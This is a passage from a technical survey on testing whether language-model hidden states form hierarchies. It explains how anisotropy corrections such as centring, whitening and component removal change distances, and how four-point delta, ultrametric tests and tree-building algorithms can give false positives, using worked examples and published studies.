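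The result depends on which vectors go into the mean. If a study centres a small set of vectors on its own average, the centred vectors sum to zero, so some of them must point away from each other. For n vectors of equal length after centring, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three vectors. A handful of concept vectors would show this negative similarity whatever the concepts were.

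Centring can create anisotropy when a prompt contains outlier tokens. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, of which 49 have hidden states of length 10 spread evenly around zero and one has a hidden state of length 1,000. The mean vector then has a length of 1,000/50 = 20. Subtracting it gives the ordinary tokens a common offset twice their own length and raises their mean cosine from 0 to 400/500, or 0.80. Researchers should therefore exclude outlier tokens from the mean.

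*Length normalisation* divides each vector by its length, so every length becomes 1 and cosines stay the same. The squared Euclidean distance between two normalised vectors is exactly twice their cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs identically, and no distance can exceed 2, however long an outlier was. If general concepts had shorter vectors than specific ones, normalisation would remove that evidence of depth in the hierarchy. Normalisation also does not remove an offset, so the usual order is to centre first, then normalise.

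*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 workshop study, measured distances between the hidden states of different prompts at each layer. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew with depth, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated or made of random tokens. The study attributes this growth mainly to hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. Differences between topics became visible with cosine distance after centring. Centring alone does not change Euclidean distances, so removing the effect of vector length must have been essential to revealing these differences.

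### Standardising, ranking and removing components

*Standardising* subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has the same variance, so a single rogue dimension can no longer dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising for this reason and report that it reveals the underlying quality of the representations. Standardising preserves the correlations between coordinates but removes differences in their scale.

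Standardising can leave a dominant direction in place if that direction does not run along a coordinate axis. If 100 coordinates all have variance 1 and every two of them have a correlation of 0.5, standardising would not rescale them. Yet the first principal component, which runs diagonally across all the coordinates, has a variance of 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, about half of the total.

*Rank-based similarity* replaces the values within each vector by their ranks and then correlates the ranks of two vectors. In a vector of 768 coordinates, the smallest value becomes 1 and the largest 768. The rogue dimension that dominates XLNet's raw cosines would have the top rank in nearly every vector and could add at most about 0.004 to the correlation. However, ranking discards how much the values within a vector differ. An offset spread over many coordinates would still raise the correlation, because it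 gives vectors similar patterns of high and low values and so similar ranks. This method therefore also needs centring first.

*Removing top components* goes back to Mu and Viswanath, who proposed it for word vectors in 2018 under the name "all-but-the-top". The procedure centres the vectors, finds the first k principal components v₁ to vₖ, and subtracts each vector's projection onto them:

x′ = (x − μ) − [(x − μ) · v₁] v₁ − … − [(x − μ) · vₖ] vₖ

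Removing k directions leaves all variation in the other directions unchanged. It discards everything in the removed directions, including any part of a taxonomy they contained, and the researcher has to choose k.

*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) gives an example where removing the top components helps. The study used hidden states from four models of different families, computed on 1,200 sentences in five languages. The sentences form a small hierarchy of 40 properties, such as being hot, grouped into 10 domains. After removal of a few top components, which mostly encode things like language identity, pairs of sentences about the same property were closest, followed by pairs from the same domain and then pairs from different domains. This held over a band of layers in every model.

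Godoy Ortiz tried every k from 1 to 10 at every layer, which gives several hundred combinations per model. The analysis sorts the pairs into seven categories: three for the same property, two for the same domain and two for different domains. If the seven averages fell in random order, they would match the hierarchy one time in 210, so a few combinations could succeed by chance. Success across a continuous band of layers in all four models is harder to attribute to chance.

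### Whitening

Whitening goes further than removing a few components, because it gives every direction the same variance. If Σ is the covariance matrix, with eigenvectors in the columns of U and eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, a common version is

z = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

ZCA whitening expresses each centred vector in terms of its principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation, and converts back to the original coordinates. Of all versions of whitening, it moves the vectors the least. The other versions differ from it only by a rotation or reflection, so they give the same distances and cosines.

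As long as no eigenvalue is zero, whitening is reversible and destroys no information in the strict sense. A linear probe without any penalty on its weights can do equally well before and after. But whitening erases the relative size of directions, and for a hierarchy that can be decisive. The leaves in the taxonomy of the first section were bird, fish, flower and tree. Bird and fish were 2 apart, as were flower and tree, and each animal was 4 away from each plant. These vectors have exactly those distances:

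- bird (1.87, 1, 0) and fish (1.87, −1, 0)
- flower (−1.87, 0, 1) and tree (−1.87, 0, −1)

The first coordinate separates animals from plants and has a variance of 3.5. The other two each have a variance of 0.5. The corrections change the distances as follows:

| Correction | Bird to fish | Bird to flower |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centring | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Centring and length normalisation | 0.94 | 1.89 |
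| Removing the top component | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Whitening | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Whitening makes all four leaves equally far apart, so the distances no longer show which ones are animals. Standardising has the same effect here, because the principal components happen to run along the coordinate axes. Removing the top principal component even puts bird closer to flower than to fish.

The equal distances don't depend on the particular numbers in this example. Whitening a set of vectors by its own covariance makes all pairs equally distant whenever the set has at most one more vector than it has dimensions, provided that the vectors vary in as many directions as their number allows. Any triangle in a plane, for example, becomes equilateral. With fewer vectors, some eigenvalues are zero, but whitening only the directions in which the vectors vary has the same result. A prompt of 500 tokens in a model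 with 4,096 dimensions would lose all its distance structure this way. Equal distances also fit a tree exactly, with every point at the end of an equally long branch from a single centre, so even 500 random vectors would fit a tree perfectly after whitening.

Whitening therefore needs a covariance matrix estimated from many more vectors than dimensions, or some limit on the influence of the small eigenvalues. Godoy Ortiz had only 1,200 sentences for between 2,048 and 3,072 dimensions and could not whiten fully, so the study keeps only the leading 128 principal components for sentence-averaged vectors and 256 for last-token vectors.

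Even this partial whitening changed the order of the pairs. Exact translations were still closest, but freely worded sentences about the same property became the farthest apart, and pairs about different properties fell in between. "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" would belong to the farthest group. Godoy Ortiz explains that concepts differ along high-variance directions, which whitening compresses, while wordings of the same concept differ along low-variance directions, which whitening stretches. Whether the same hidden states support or contradict a hierarchy of properties and domains can therefore depend on the distance used.

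*Shrinkage* is a compromise between whitening and doing nothing. Before whitening, it mixes the covariance matrix with an even one:

Σ′ = (1 − β) Σ + β v I

where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance and β lies between 0 and 1. A β of 0 gives full whitening, and a β of 1 gives centring with a uniform change of scale. Ledoit and Wolf developed a well-known method for estimating β from the data.

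*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a measure of how compressed a model's representations are with a variant that replaces v with the largest eigenvalue and sets β to 0.9. This turns eigenvalues of 100 and 1 into 100 and 90.1, which nearly removes the unevenness in that measure. If the variant were applied before whitening, it would leave the original unevenness almost intact, because whitening would then divide by two nearly equal standard deviations.

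Zang and colleagues observed that the eigenvalues of language models fall steeply at first and then form a long tail of small, nearly constant values, which they describe as dominated by noise. If they are right, full whitening amplifies this noise until it counts as much as the leading components. But low variance alone doesn't show that a direction is noise. Researchers can recover information from some low-variance directions with near-perfect accuracy.

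### Effects that corrections remove and create

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports one such case. It compares four measures of how far multilingual models share representations across languages, using 21 models from five families and text in ten languages. One measure keeps just enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance, fits a normal distribution to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.

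In every model with a high score, two components were enough to explain 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaked, although the hidden states had between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. The procedure keeps at least two components, so one may have been enough. At these layers, probes identified a token's language no better than chance from the two components, but with 96–99% accuracy from the components that the measure had discarded. The languages looked mixed because the measure had discarded the directions that distinguish them. XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702 components to explain 98% of the variance and scored only 0.03, the same as a model trained mainly on English.

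A measure based on nearest neighbours under cosine similarity, computed in the full space, was more stable. Centring changed its peak score by at most 0.010 in any model for single tokens, but by up to 0.127 for the average vector of each sentence. The offset derivation suggests that this happens because averaging shrinks the remainders, which partly cancel, but leaves the offset at full length. With an offset of 3 and independent remainders of length 1, averaging 25 tokens reduces the remainders to about 0.2 and raises the cosine of unrelated sentences from 0.90 to 0.996.

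Holmström and colleagues also tested which measures predict how well a model fine-tuned on English tasks performs in other languages. The nearest-neighbour measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this performance, compared with 0.52 for the measure that keeps 98% of the variance. The models come from only five families, so the exact figures are less reliable than the ordering. A third measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), had a correlation of 0.14. CKA measures whether sentences that are similar to each other in one language are also similar in another. Holmström and colleagues think that the shared direction of the cone inflates it, but their formula centres the data first, so a common offset cannot affect it. Dominant dimensions are a more likely cause, since centring leaves them in place and CKA weights directions by their variance.

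*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) found that whitening can also change the outcome of a significance test. WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, measures associations such as the one between flowers and pleasantness. It scores each flower or insect word by taking the word's average cosine with a list of pleasant words and subtracting its average cosine with a list of unpleasant words. It then divides the difference between the average scores for flowers and insects by the standard deviation of all the scores.

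Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on seven sets of embeddings, before and after ZCA whitening. They estimated the whitening from up to 100,000 words or sentences per model and added 0.001 to every eigenvalue. Whitening would stretch a direction with a variance of 0.00001 by a factor of 316 without this addition, and by a factor of 31 with it. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance after whitening, 10 gained it and 48 did neither. Some effects changed sign. In GPT-2, the association of musical instruments with pleasantness, relative to weapons, went from −0.87 to 1.05.

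An offset alone can't explain these changes if the remainders have equal length and are perpendicular to it. In that case, the offset divides every cosine difference by the same number, and this factor cancels when WEAT divides by the standard deviation. The changes must come from remainders that differ in length or aren't perpendicular to the offset, from dominant dimensions, or from whitening itself. The study compares raw vectors only with whitened ones, so it doesn't show whether centring would have been enough. The severity of the cone is also a poor guide to how many results will change. RoBERTa, with a mean cosine of 0.954, had one changed result out of ten, while word2vec, with 0.059, had three.

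A change also doesn't show which of the two results is right. Ono and colleagues point out that people reliably associate flowers with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness, so raw embeddings that lack these associations are probably distorted. By the same reasoning, whitening worsened a version of RoBERTa trained to tell sentences apart. Its association for instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant.

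Comparisons with human similarity ratings are also mixed. On WordSim-353, a benchmark of word pairs, the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosine similarities and the ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62 after whitening. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, BERT's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Two models trained to spread sentences apart also declined on that benchmark, from 0.84 to 0.79 and from 0.85 to 0.81. Of these four cases, whitening helped only the one where cosine similarity had matched the ratings least well.

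### The conflict between isotropy and clusters

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* claims that isotropy rules out clusters. This matters for every correction because a taxonomy groups its members into clusters within clusters. The paper measures clustering by the *silhouette score*, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A perfect score requires points in the same cluster to coincide. According to the paper's derivation, isotropy requires all distances to be as large as possible, including those within clusters. Both requirements could then be met only if every point had a cluster to itself.

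A square is a counterexample to this strict version. If a quarter of the points are at each of the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the IsoScore is 1. Each corner is a cluster of coincident points, so the silhouette score is also 1. The derivation goes wrong where it drops the normalisation of the variances. Doubling every vector doubles all the distances but leaves the IsoScore unchanged, so isotropy cannot require large distances.

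A weaker version of the claim does hold, and it covers most practical cases. If c clusters have each collapsed to a point, they span at most c − 1 dimensions. Their participation ratio is then at most c − 1, and in a space of n dimensions

IsoScore ≤ (c − 2) / (n − 1)

Ten tight clusters in 768 dimensions can reach 8/767, or about 0.01. The conflict arises because language models have far more dimensions than most classifications have categories.

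Even loose clusters can register as anisotropy. Suppose two equally large groups in 100 dimensions each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are at 10 and −10 on one coordinate. The variance of the whole set along that coordinate is 101, and its participation ratio is 200²/(101² + 99), or 3.9. The single cloud with one dominant coordinate had the same value, so the participation ratio cannot be used to distinguish a division into two categories from a meaningless stretch.

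The paper's experiments are consistent with the weaker version. Each took existing sentence or word vectors and adjusted them directly, over 1,000 steps, so that a linear classifier could sort them by sentiment, logical relation, part of speech or broad WordNet category. In all four tasks the silhouette score rose and the IsoScore fell. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.81 for sentiment to −0.98 for the WordNet categories. The paper acknowledges that this result concerns vectors trained directly for classification and may not apply to the inner layers of a deep network.

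This conflict may explain why isotropy corrections have a mixed record. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* notes that most of the favourable evidence, starting with Mu and Viswanath, comes from tasks that rank pairs by degree of similarity, where clusters create unhelpful jumps in similarity. For clustering tasks, earlier work found that high anisotropy gives better results. A taxonomy is more like the clustering tasks, so a correction's success on similarity benchmarks doesn't show that it is suitable for testing hierarchy.

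*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai et al., 2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argued that the space is isotropic within the clusters. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) took this to suggest that the models already make full use of their space, and advised against correcting transformers to improve their performance, based on its experiments.

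The local version does not hold for every model. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) sorted hidden states into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean, and measured isotropy again. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from isotropic. The paper suggests that Cai and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they used cosine similarity. This is plausible, since a cluster whose mean is zero can have a mean cosine near zero even when one dimension dominates.

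*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* reports that the dominant directions within clusters also encode identifiable content, which is structural information for punctuation and very common words, and tense for verbs. Removing these directions improved results on tasks about word meaning, but would ruin a study of tense. Centring each cluster separately causes a further problem for hierarchy tests, because it gives all the clusters the same centre. In the four-leaf example, centring animals and plants separately would leave bird 2 away from fish and 1.41 from flower, the same distances as after removing the top component.

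## Testing whether distances fit a tree

The most direct test for hierarchy is whether the distances among a set of hidden states could be path lengths in some tree. But the simplest trees have no levels of generality. Distances fit such a tree perfectly when the points are all equally far apart or lie on a straight line.

### The four-point condition

There are three ways to split four points w, x, y and z into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

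- d(w, x) + d(y, z)
- d(w, y) + d(x, z)
- d(w, z) + d(x, y)

Let L be the largest of these sums, M the middle one and S the smallest. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (2025) gives the theorem behind the test, which is that a set of distances is a tree metric if and only if L = M for every four points.

The taxonomy from the first section shows why. Bird and fish are 2 apart, as are flower and tree, so that split gives a sum of 4. The other two splits pair each animal with a plant, and both give 8 because each counts the path from "animal" through "organism" to "plant" twice. Half the difference between 8 and 4 is 2, the length of that path.

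The four-point delta measures how far four points are from meeting the condition:

delta = (L − M) / 2

Relative delta divides this by the largest distance in the set. Four small examples show what counts as a tree:

| Four points | The three sums | Delta | Relative delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, fish, flower, tree | 4, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Path: 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line | 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Star: every two points 2 apart | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
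| Square with side 1 | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.414 | 0.293 |

Only the square fails the test. The star is also a tree, with each point on its own branch from a single centre, so delta does not distinguish it from the taxonomy.

Relative delta cannot exceed 0.5 in any metric space. Let p and q be the two distances that make up L, with p at least as large as q. By the triangle inequality, p is at most the length of the path through either of the other two points. Adding these two inequalities gives 2p ≤ M + S ≤ 2M, so M is at least p. Delta is then at most (p + q − p)/2 = q/2, which is at most half the largest distance. The four corners of a square city block reach this limit if we measure distance along the streets, because neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart.

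Euclidean distances have a lower limit because they also obey Ptolemy's inequality: the product pq is at most the sum of the corresponding products for the other two splits. The product of two numbers is at most the square of half their sum, so pq ≤ (M/2)² + (S/2)² ≤ M²/2. This makes M at least √(2pq), and

delta ≤ (p + q)/2 − √(pq/2)

As q goes from p/2 to p, the right-hand side rises from 0.25p to 0.293p. If q is below p/2, the earlier limit of q/2 keeps delta under 0.25p. Relative delta is therefore at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, and the square reaches this maximum. Yang and colleagues report some hidden-state medians close to 1, which their published formula cannot produce.

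Conventions for scaling delta differ, so the same points can have several scores. *Poincaré GloVe* (2018), a study of word vectors in curved space, doubles delta and divides by the average distance instead of the largest. The square then scores 0.73. If we double delta but divide by the largest distance, the square scores 0.59.

### Worst case, average and sample

Gromov's original definition takes the largest delta over all groups of four points. *Computing the Gromov hyperbolicity of a discrete metric space* (Fournier, Ismail and Vigneron, 2012) notes that checking every group takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of points. A prompt of 500 tokens has about 2.6 billion groups. One shortcut is to fix a reference point and check only the groups that contain it, which leaves about 21 million. The largest delta among those groups is at least half the true maximum.

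Yang and colleagues sample 2,000 groups for each prompt and layer. A random sample estimates the mean delta well, but it can easily miss the maximum. If one group in a million violates the condition badly, 2,000 draws have a 0.2% chance of including one.

*Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope* (2026) recomputed delta exactly for several standard graphs and compared the results with an earlier paper's approximations, some of which were far off. The exact value was 2 instead of 1 for a graph of airports, 4.5 instead of 3.5 for PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers, and 4 instead of 11 for Cora, another citation graph. The first two approximations could be too low because the algorithm missed the groups of points with the largest values, but a sample cannot exceed the true maximum. Even a definition of delta that doubles the value would give only 8 for Cora, so the two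 calculations for that graph must have differed in some other way.

The maximum delta and the mean delta also support different conclusions. Fournier and colleagues cite Gromov's result that if the largest delta among n points is δ, some tree matches every distance to within 2δ log₂ n. For 500 points this is about 18δ, so a maximum relative delta of 0.01 allows errors of up to 18% of the largest distance.

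Chatterjee and Sloman (2019), in *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz*, point out that a single bad group is enough to make the maximum large, and they replace it with an average. They fix a reference point r and assign each pair of points a similarity:

similarity of x and y = (d(x, r) + d(y, r) − d(x, y)) / 2

In a tree, the similarity of x and y is the length of the part shared by the paths from r to x and from r to y. Chatterjee and Sloman prove that if the average violation of the tree condition is small enough, some tree reproduces the similarities with a small average error, however many points there are. Their proof does not give a useful threshold for the average violation.

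Yim (2026), in *A Quantitative Tree-Likeness Bound from Average Hyperbolicity*, shows that if the largest similarity is 1, the average error of the best tree is at most 2.85 times the cube root of the average violation. The average violation here is a third of the mean four-point delta over groups that contain r, because it counts only one of the three ways to split each group. A mean delta of 0.003 therefore guarantees an average error below 0.29, which is only a weak bound. Yim also constructs cases in which the error equals the square root of the average violation, or about 0.03 for the same delta, so the worst possible error for that delta is between about 0.03 and 0.29.

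### Ultrametric distances

A stricter test uses three points at a time. Distances are ultrametric if no side of a triangle is longer than the longer of the other two:

d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z))

Under an ultrametric, every triangle is either equilateral or isosceles with a short base. Bird, fish and flower form an isosceles triangle with sides of 2, 4 and 4. Replacing "fish" with the more general "animal" changes the sides to 1, 3 and 4, which fails the test. Three evenly spaced points on a path also fail, because their sides are 1, 1 and 2. All ultrametric distances are tree metrics, but a tree metric is ultrametric only when the points are at equal depth, such as the leaves of a balanced taxonomy.

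Murtagh, in *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit*, samples triangles and counts each as ultrametric if its two largest angles differ by no more than 2 degrees. Zubarev (2013), in *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, uses side lengths instead of angles. His index is 1 minus the ratio of the middle side to the longest side, averaged over all triangles. It is 0 for ultrametric distances and at most 0.5 for any distances.

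### Equidistant points pass both tests

Murtagh applied the angle test to random points without any structure and to two well-separated clusters. The single cloud had 100 points, with independent normal coordinates of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The clusters had 100 points each and the same standard deviation, with a mean of 0 in every coordinate for one cluster and 10 for the other. The table gives the proportions of 300 sampled triangles that passed:

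| Dimensions | One cloud, isosceles | One cloud, equilateral | Two clusters, isosceles | Two clusters, equilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

In 200,000 dimensions, three runs with a single structureless cloud gave total scores of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96. Murtagh concludes that data become inherently more hierarchical as the number of dimensions grows, but acknowledges that equal distances are a trivial case. For language models, this trivial case is a false positive. In 20 dimensions, the clusters have a lower total score (0.08) than the structureless cloud (0.13), so the total depends more on the number of dimensions than on whether there are groups.

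The split between isosceles and equilateral triangles is more informative. With two equal clusters, about three quarters of random triangles have corners in both, and these should be isosceles. The other quarter lie within one cluster and should be equilateral. In 20,000 dimensions, the proportions are close to these values, at 0.74 isosceles and 0.22 equilateral.

Zubarev proves that if points have independent random coordinates with the same means and variance σ², the distance between any two of them, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, approaches √2 σ as the number of dimensions grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because a squared distance is a sum of many independent terms, and such sums vary little relative to their size. A second theorem covers points from a nested process, in which random centres have random subcentres around them, and so on. The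 distances then approach an ultrametric with a separate value for each level. Zubarev generated nine points in 10,000 dimensions, three around each of three centres. Distances ranged from 1.40 to 1.42 within groups and from 1.96 to 2.03 between groups.

The single cloud and the nested points both have an index near 0, but only the nested points have more than one typical distance. A histogram of the distances would show one peak for the cloud and two for the nested points.

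The way researchers encode data can also raise the score. In a data set of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, 1.7% of triangles were ultrametric. After Murtagh recoded the ranks of the measurements as 123 columns of zeros and ones, 94.8% of triangles were ultrametric.

Changing the distance formula can have a similar effect. *Poincaré GloVe* starts with a number for each pair of words, which rises as the words occur together less often than their separate frequencies would suggest. It then tries eight functions for turning this number into a distance. With an exponential function, the ratio of twice the mean delta to the average distance is 0.90. The ratio falls to 0.081 when the number itself is the distance, to 0.041 with its square root, and to 0.003 with the function that compresses large values most. The paper takes the low ratios as a reason to embed words in hyperbolic space,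 which suits trees. But all eight functions use the same word counts, and compression makes the distances more nearly equal. A low ratio alone therefore can't show whether the words form a taxonomy or the formula has made their distances nearly equal.

### How anisotropy changes the score

Whether points become equidistant depends less on the number of dimensions than on how evenly the variance is spread over them. Murtagh (2008), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, reports a condition from Ahn and colleagues under which this happens for points from a normal distribution. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, divided by the square of the eigenvalues' sum, must approach zero. This quantity is 1 divided by the participation ratio, so the participation ratio must grow without limit.

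We can work out how quickly delta falls. Suppose four points come from a normal distribution with mean zero and eigenvalues λ. For the first way of splitting them into pairs,

|w − x|² + |y − z|² = (|w|² + |x|² + |y|² + |z|²) − 2(w · x + y · z)

The first bracket is the same for all three splits, so the sums differ only in their inner products. Each inner product has mean 0 and variance Σλ², so the last term has variance 8Σλ².

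If the participation ratio is large, all distances are close to a typical distance t, where t² = 2Σλ. A small change in a squared distance then changes the distance by about that amount divided by 2t. The part of each sum of distances that differs between splits therefore has a variance of 8Σλ²/(4t²), which equals t² divided by twice the participation ratio. These three parts are uncorrelated and roughly normal. The largest of three independent standard normal numbers exceeds the middle one by 0.85 on average, and delta is half the gap, so

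mean delta / t ≈ 0.42 / √(2 × participation ratio)

A structureless cloud with a participation ratio of 4,096 scores about 0.005, and one with a participation ratio of 100 scores about 0.03. The largest delta in a sample of 2,000 groups would be several times the mean.

Moderate anisotropy thus makes a structureless cloud look *less* tree-like, by a factor of about six in this comparison. One layer may have a higher delta than another simply because fewer dimensions carry its variance. A fixed threshold for delta would also treat the two clouds differently, although neither contains a hierarchy.

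The formula no longer holds when a single direction dominates. In the extreme case all the points lie on a line, and delta is exactly zero. To see what happens on the way there, take four points that are all 1 apart and move them to positions 0, s, 2s and 3s along a new perpendicular direction. Points that are k steps apart now have a distance of √(1 + k²s²):

| Step s | Share of variance along the new direction | Relative delta |
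|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.026 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.0003 |

As the new direction's share of the variance grows, the points change from a star to nearly a path. Both shapes are trees, but the points fit a tree worst in between. Delta returns to 0.005, its value for an even cloud in 4,096 dimensions, only when the new direction holds more than 90% of the variance. Massive activations can produce shares this large, so a very low delta is a reason to check the top component's share before looking for a taxonomy.

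A distant point also lowers relative delta, as the previous section showed for an outlier token. The smallest example is a unit square with a fifth point 100 above its centre. The corners of the square still have a delta of 0.414, the largest of any four of the five points. But the largest distance is now 100, so the maximum relative delta falls from 0.293 to about 0.004, even though the square is no more like a tree than before.

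### Real trees that fail

The test can also miss a hierarchy if it uses plain distances instead of squared ones. In 2019 Coenen and colleagues described a natural way to place a tree in a vector space, by giving each link a direction perpendicular to all the others. If every link has length 1, the vector from one node to another is the sum of the link vectors between them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance equals the number of links. The squared distances therefore match the tree exactly, but the plain distances are the square roots of its path lengths.

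For a path of four nodes, the plain distances are 1 for one link, √2 for two and √3 for three. The three sums are 2, 2.73 and 2.83, so delta is 0.048 and relative delta is 0.028. Although the path is a perfect tree, its relative delta is about six times the average for structureless points in 4,096 dimensions.

The problem does not affect trees whose points all have equal depth. Zubarev notes that applying an increasing function that starts at zero to an ultrametric gives another ultrametric. The square root is such a function, so the four leaves of the taxonomy would still have a delta of zero under this placement. The problem does affect sets that mix general and specific nodes, such as "organism", "animal" and "bird", and these sets show most clearly whether a model represents levels of generality.

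Squared distances, however, need not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the limits of 0.5 and 0.293 no longer apply. The points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, which fit a path exactly in plain distance, have a relative delta of 0.11 in squared distance. Structureless data can still fit a tree, because any set of perpendicular vectors, whatever their lengths, forms an exact star-shaped tree in squared distance. Researchers therefore have to decide before seeing the results which kind of distance they expect to match a tree.

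A different denominator removes some of these problems. Instead of dividing by the largest distance, we can divide the gap between the top two sums by the gap between the largest and the smallest:

(L − M) / (L − S)

In a real tree, L − S is twice the length of the branch that separates the two pairs, so the ratio compares the misfit with the branching. Biologists use it to judge how well data fit an evolutionary tree. The ratio is 0 for the four leaves of the taxonomy, 0.12 for the path with perpendicular links and 1 for the square. In a structureless normal cloud with a large participation ratio, L − M and M − S follow the same distribution, so the ratio averages 0.5 whether the participation ratio is 100 or 4,096. The ratio is undefined for an exact star because both gaps are zero. Points on a line also give a ratio of 0, so the check for a dominant direction is still needed.

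### Algorithms that always return a tree

Some methods build a tree from the distances instead of testing for one. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with every point on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. *Neighbour joining*, which biologists use to reconstruct evolution, starts with every point joined to one centre and repeatedly connects a chosen pair to a new node. A *spanning tree* algorithm links all the points without forming a loop. All three return a tree for any input, including random numbers.

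In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) build spanning trees from the hidden states of each layer. They turn Euclidean distances into similarities and let each token link to an earlier one. They prove that the resulting tree links each token to the most similar earlier token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measure the share of connected four-token pieces whose tokens are consecutive in the text. This share rises towards the middle layers and falls in the upper ones.

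To check whether the construction alone produces the pattern, Sakajo and colleagues shuffled the input tokens and found fewer such pieces. This is good evidence that the hidden states reflect the natural order of the text. It doesn't show that the distances fit a tree, because the procedure would return a tree even if all the tokens were almost equally far apart, with tiny random differences determining each link. Sakajo and colleagues describe their trees as a summary of the relationships between tokens, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model organises tokens in a hierarchy.

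Researchers need to test the fit by comparing path lengths in the finished tree with the original distances. These can differ widely, as with ten points spaced 1 apart on a line. *Single linkage*, a version of hierarchical clustering, measures the distance between two groups by their closest members. It merges all ten points at a height of 1, so the two end points are 1 apart in the tree but 9 apart on the line. Murtagh calls this chaining the "friends of friends" effect. *Complete linkage*, which uses the farthest members, can place neighbours too far apart. Its last merge has a height of 9, so two neighbours that are 1 apart on the line are 9 apart in the tree.

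A small error is not enough to show a hierarchy, because nearly equidistant points fit a star, a tree with no inner branches, with hardly any error. The inner branches, which separate groups of points, must also be long compared with the typical error. In the seven-node taxonomy, the inner path between the animals and the plants has length 2, half the largest distance, and the error is zero. In a structureless cloud with a large participation ratio, the apparent inner branches are only about as long as the error.

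## Published measurements of tree-likeness in language models

Three studies apply the tests from the previous section to trained models. Menglin Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, report that input embeddings have a strongly tree-like geometry and base a fine-tuning method on it. Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025), in *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, compare four models and link tree-likeness to performance. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas*, led by Zhichao Yang, maps delta across the layers of ten models.

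| | Menglin Yang and colleagues | Chourasia and colleagues | Zhichao Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Input embeddings of a prompt's tokens | One vector per protein | Hidden states of a prompt's tokens, at every layer |
| Distance | Euclidean | Euclidean and hyperbolic | Euclidean |
| Score | Twice delta, divided by the largest distance | Delta, not divided by anything | Delta, divided by the largest distance |
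| Correction for anisotropy | None | None | None in the main results |
| Comparison | Sphere, graphs, trees | Sphere, dense graph, hyperbolic disc | One untrained network, without numbers |

None of the three compares its vectors with structureless points that have the same spread over directions.

### What structureless points would score

Menglin Yang's group tested four models on four sets of arithmetic word problems. The average score of the input embeddings was between 0.06 and 0.12, and between 0.06 and 0.08 for LLaMA3-8B. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), also gives scores for the last hidden states, which were 0.23 to 0.26 for LLaMA3-8B and reached 0.34 for LLaMA-7B. Both papers double delta. Without the doubling, the ranges across all four models are 0.03 to 0.06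 for the embeddings and about 0.12 to 0.17 for the hidden states.

The embeddings look very tree-like next to the reference values in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning*, which are 0.99 for a sphere, 0.62 for a random graph, 0.40 for the PubMed citation graph and 0 for a tree. But the sphere's score uses distances along its surface, while the embeddings' scores use Euclidean distances, which cannot give a score above 0.59. Four points equally spaced around the sphere's equator show the difference. Along the surface, neighbours are a quarter turn apart and opposite points are half a turn apart, which gives a doubled relative delta of 1. With straight-line distances, the same points are the corners of a square and score 0.59.

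The references also include a "scale-free" graph, in which a few nodes have very many links. It scores 0.00. Since only tree metrics score exactly zero, this graph adds little as a reference beyond the tree.

A more useful reference would be a structureless cloud. The workshop paper describes sampling 1,000 groups of four points and keeping the largest delta. In a normal cloud with a typical distance t, the largest delta in 1,000 groups is nearly five times the average delta from the previous section. With the doubling, this gives

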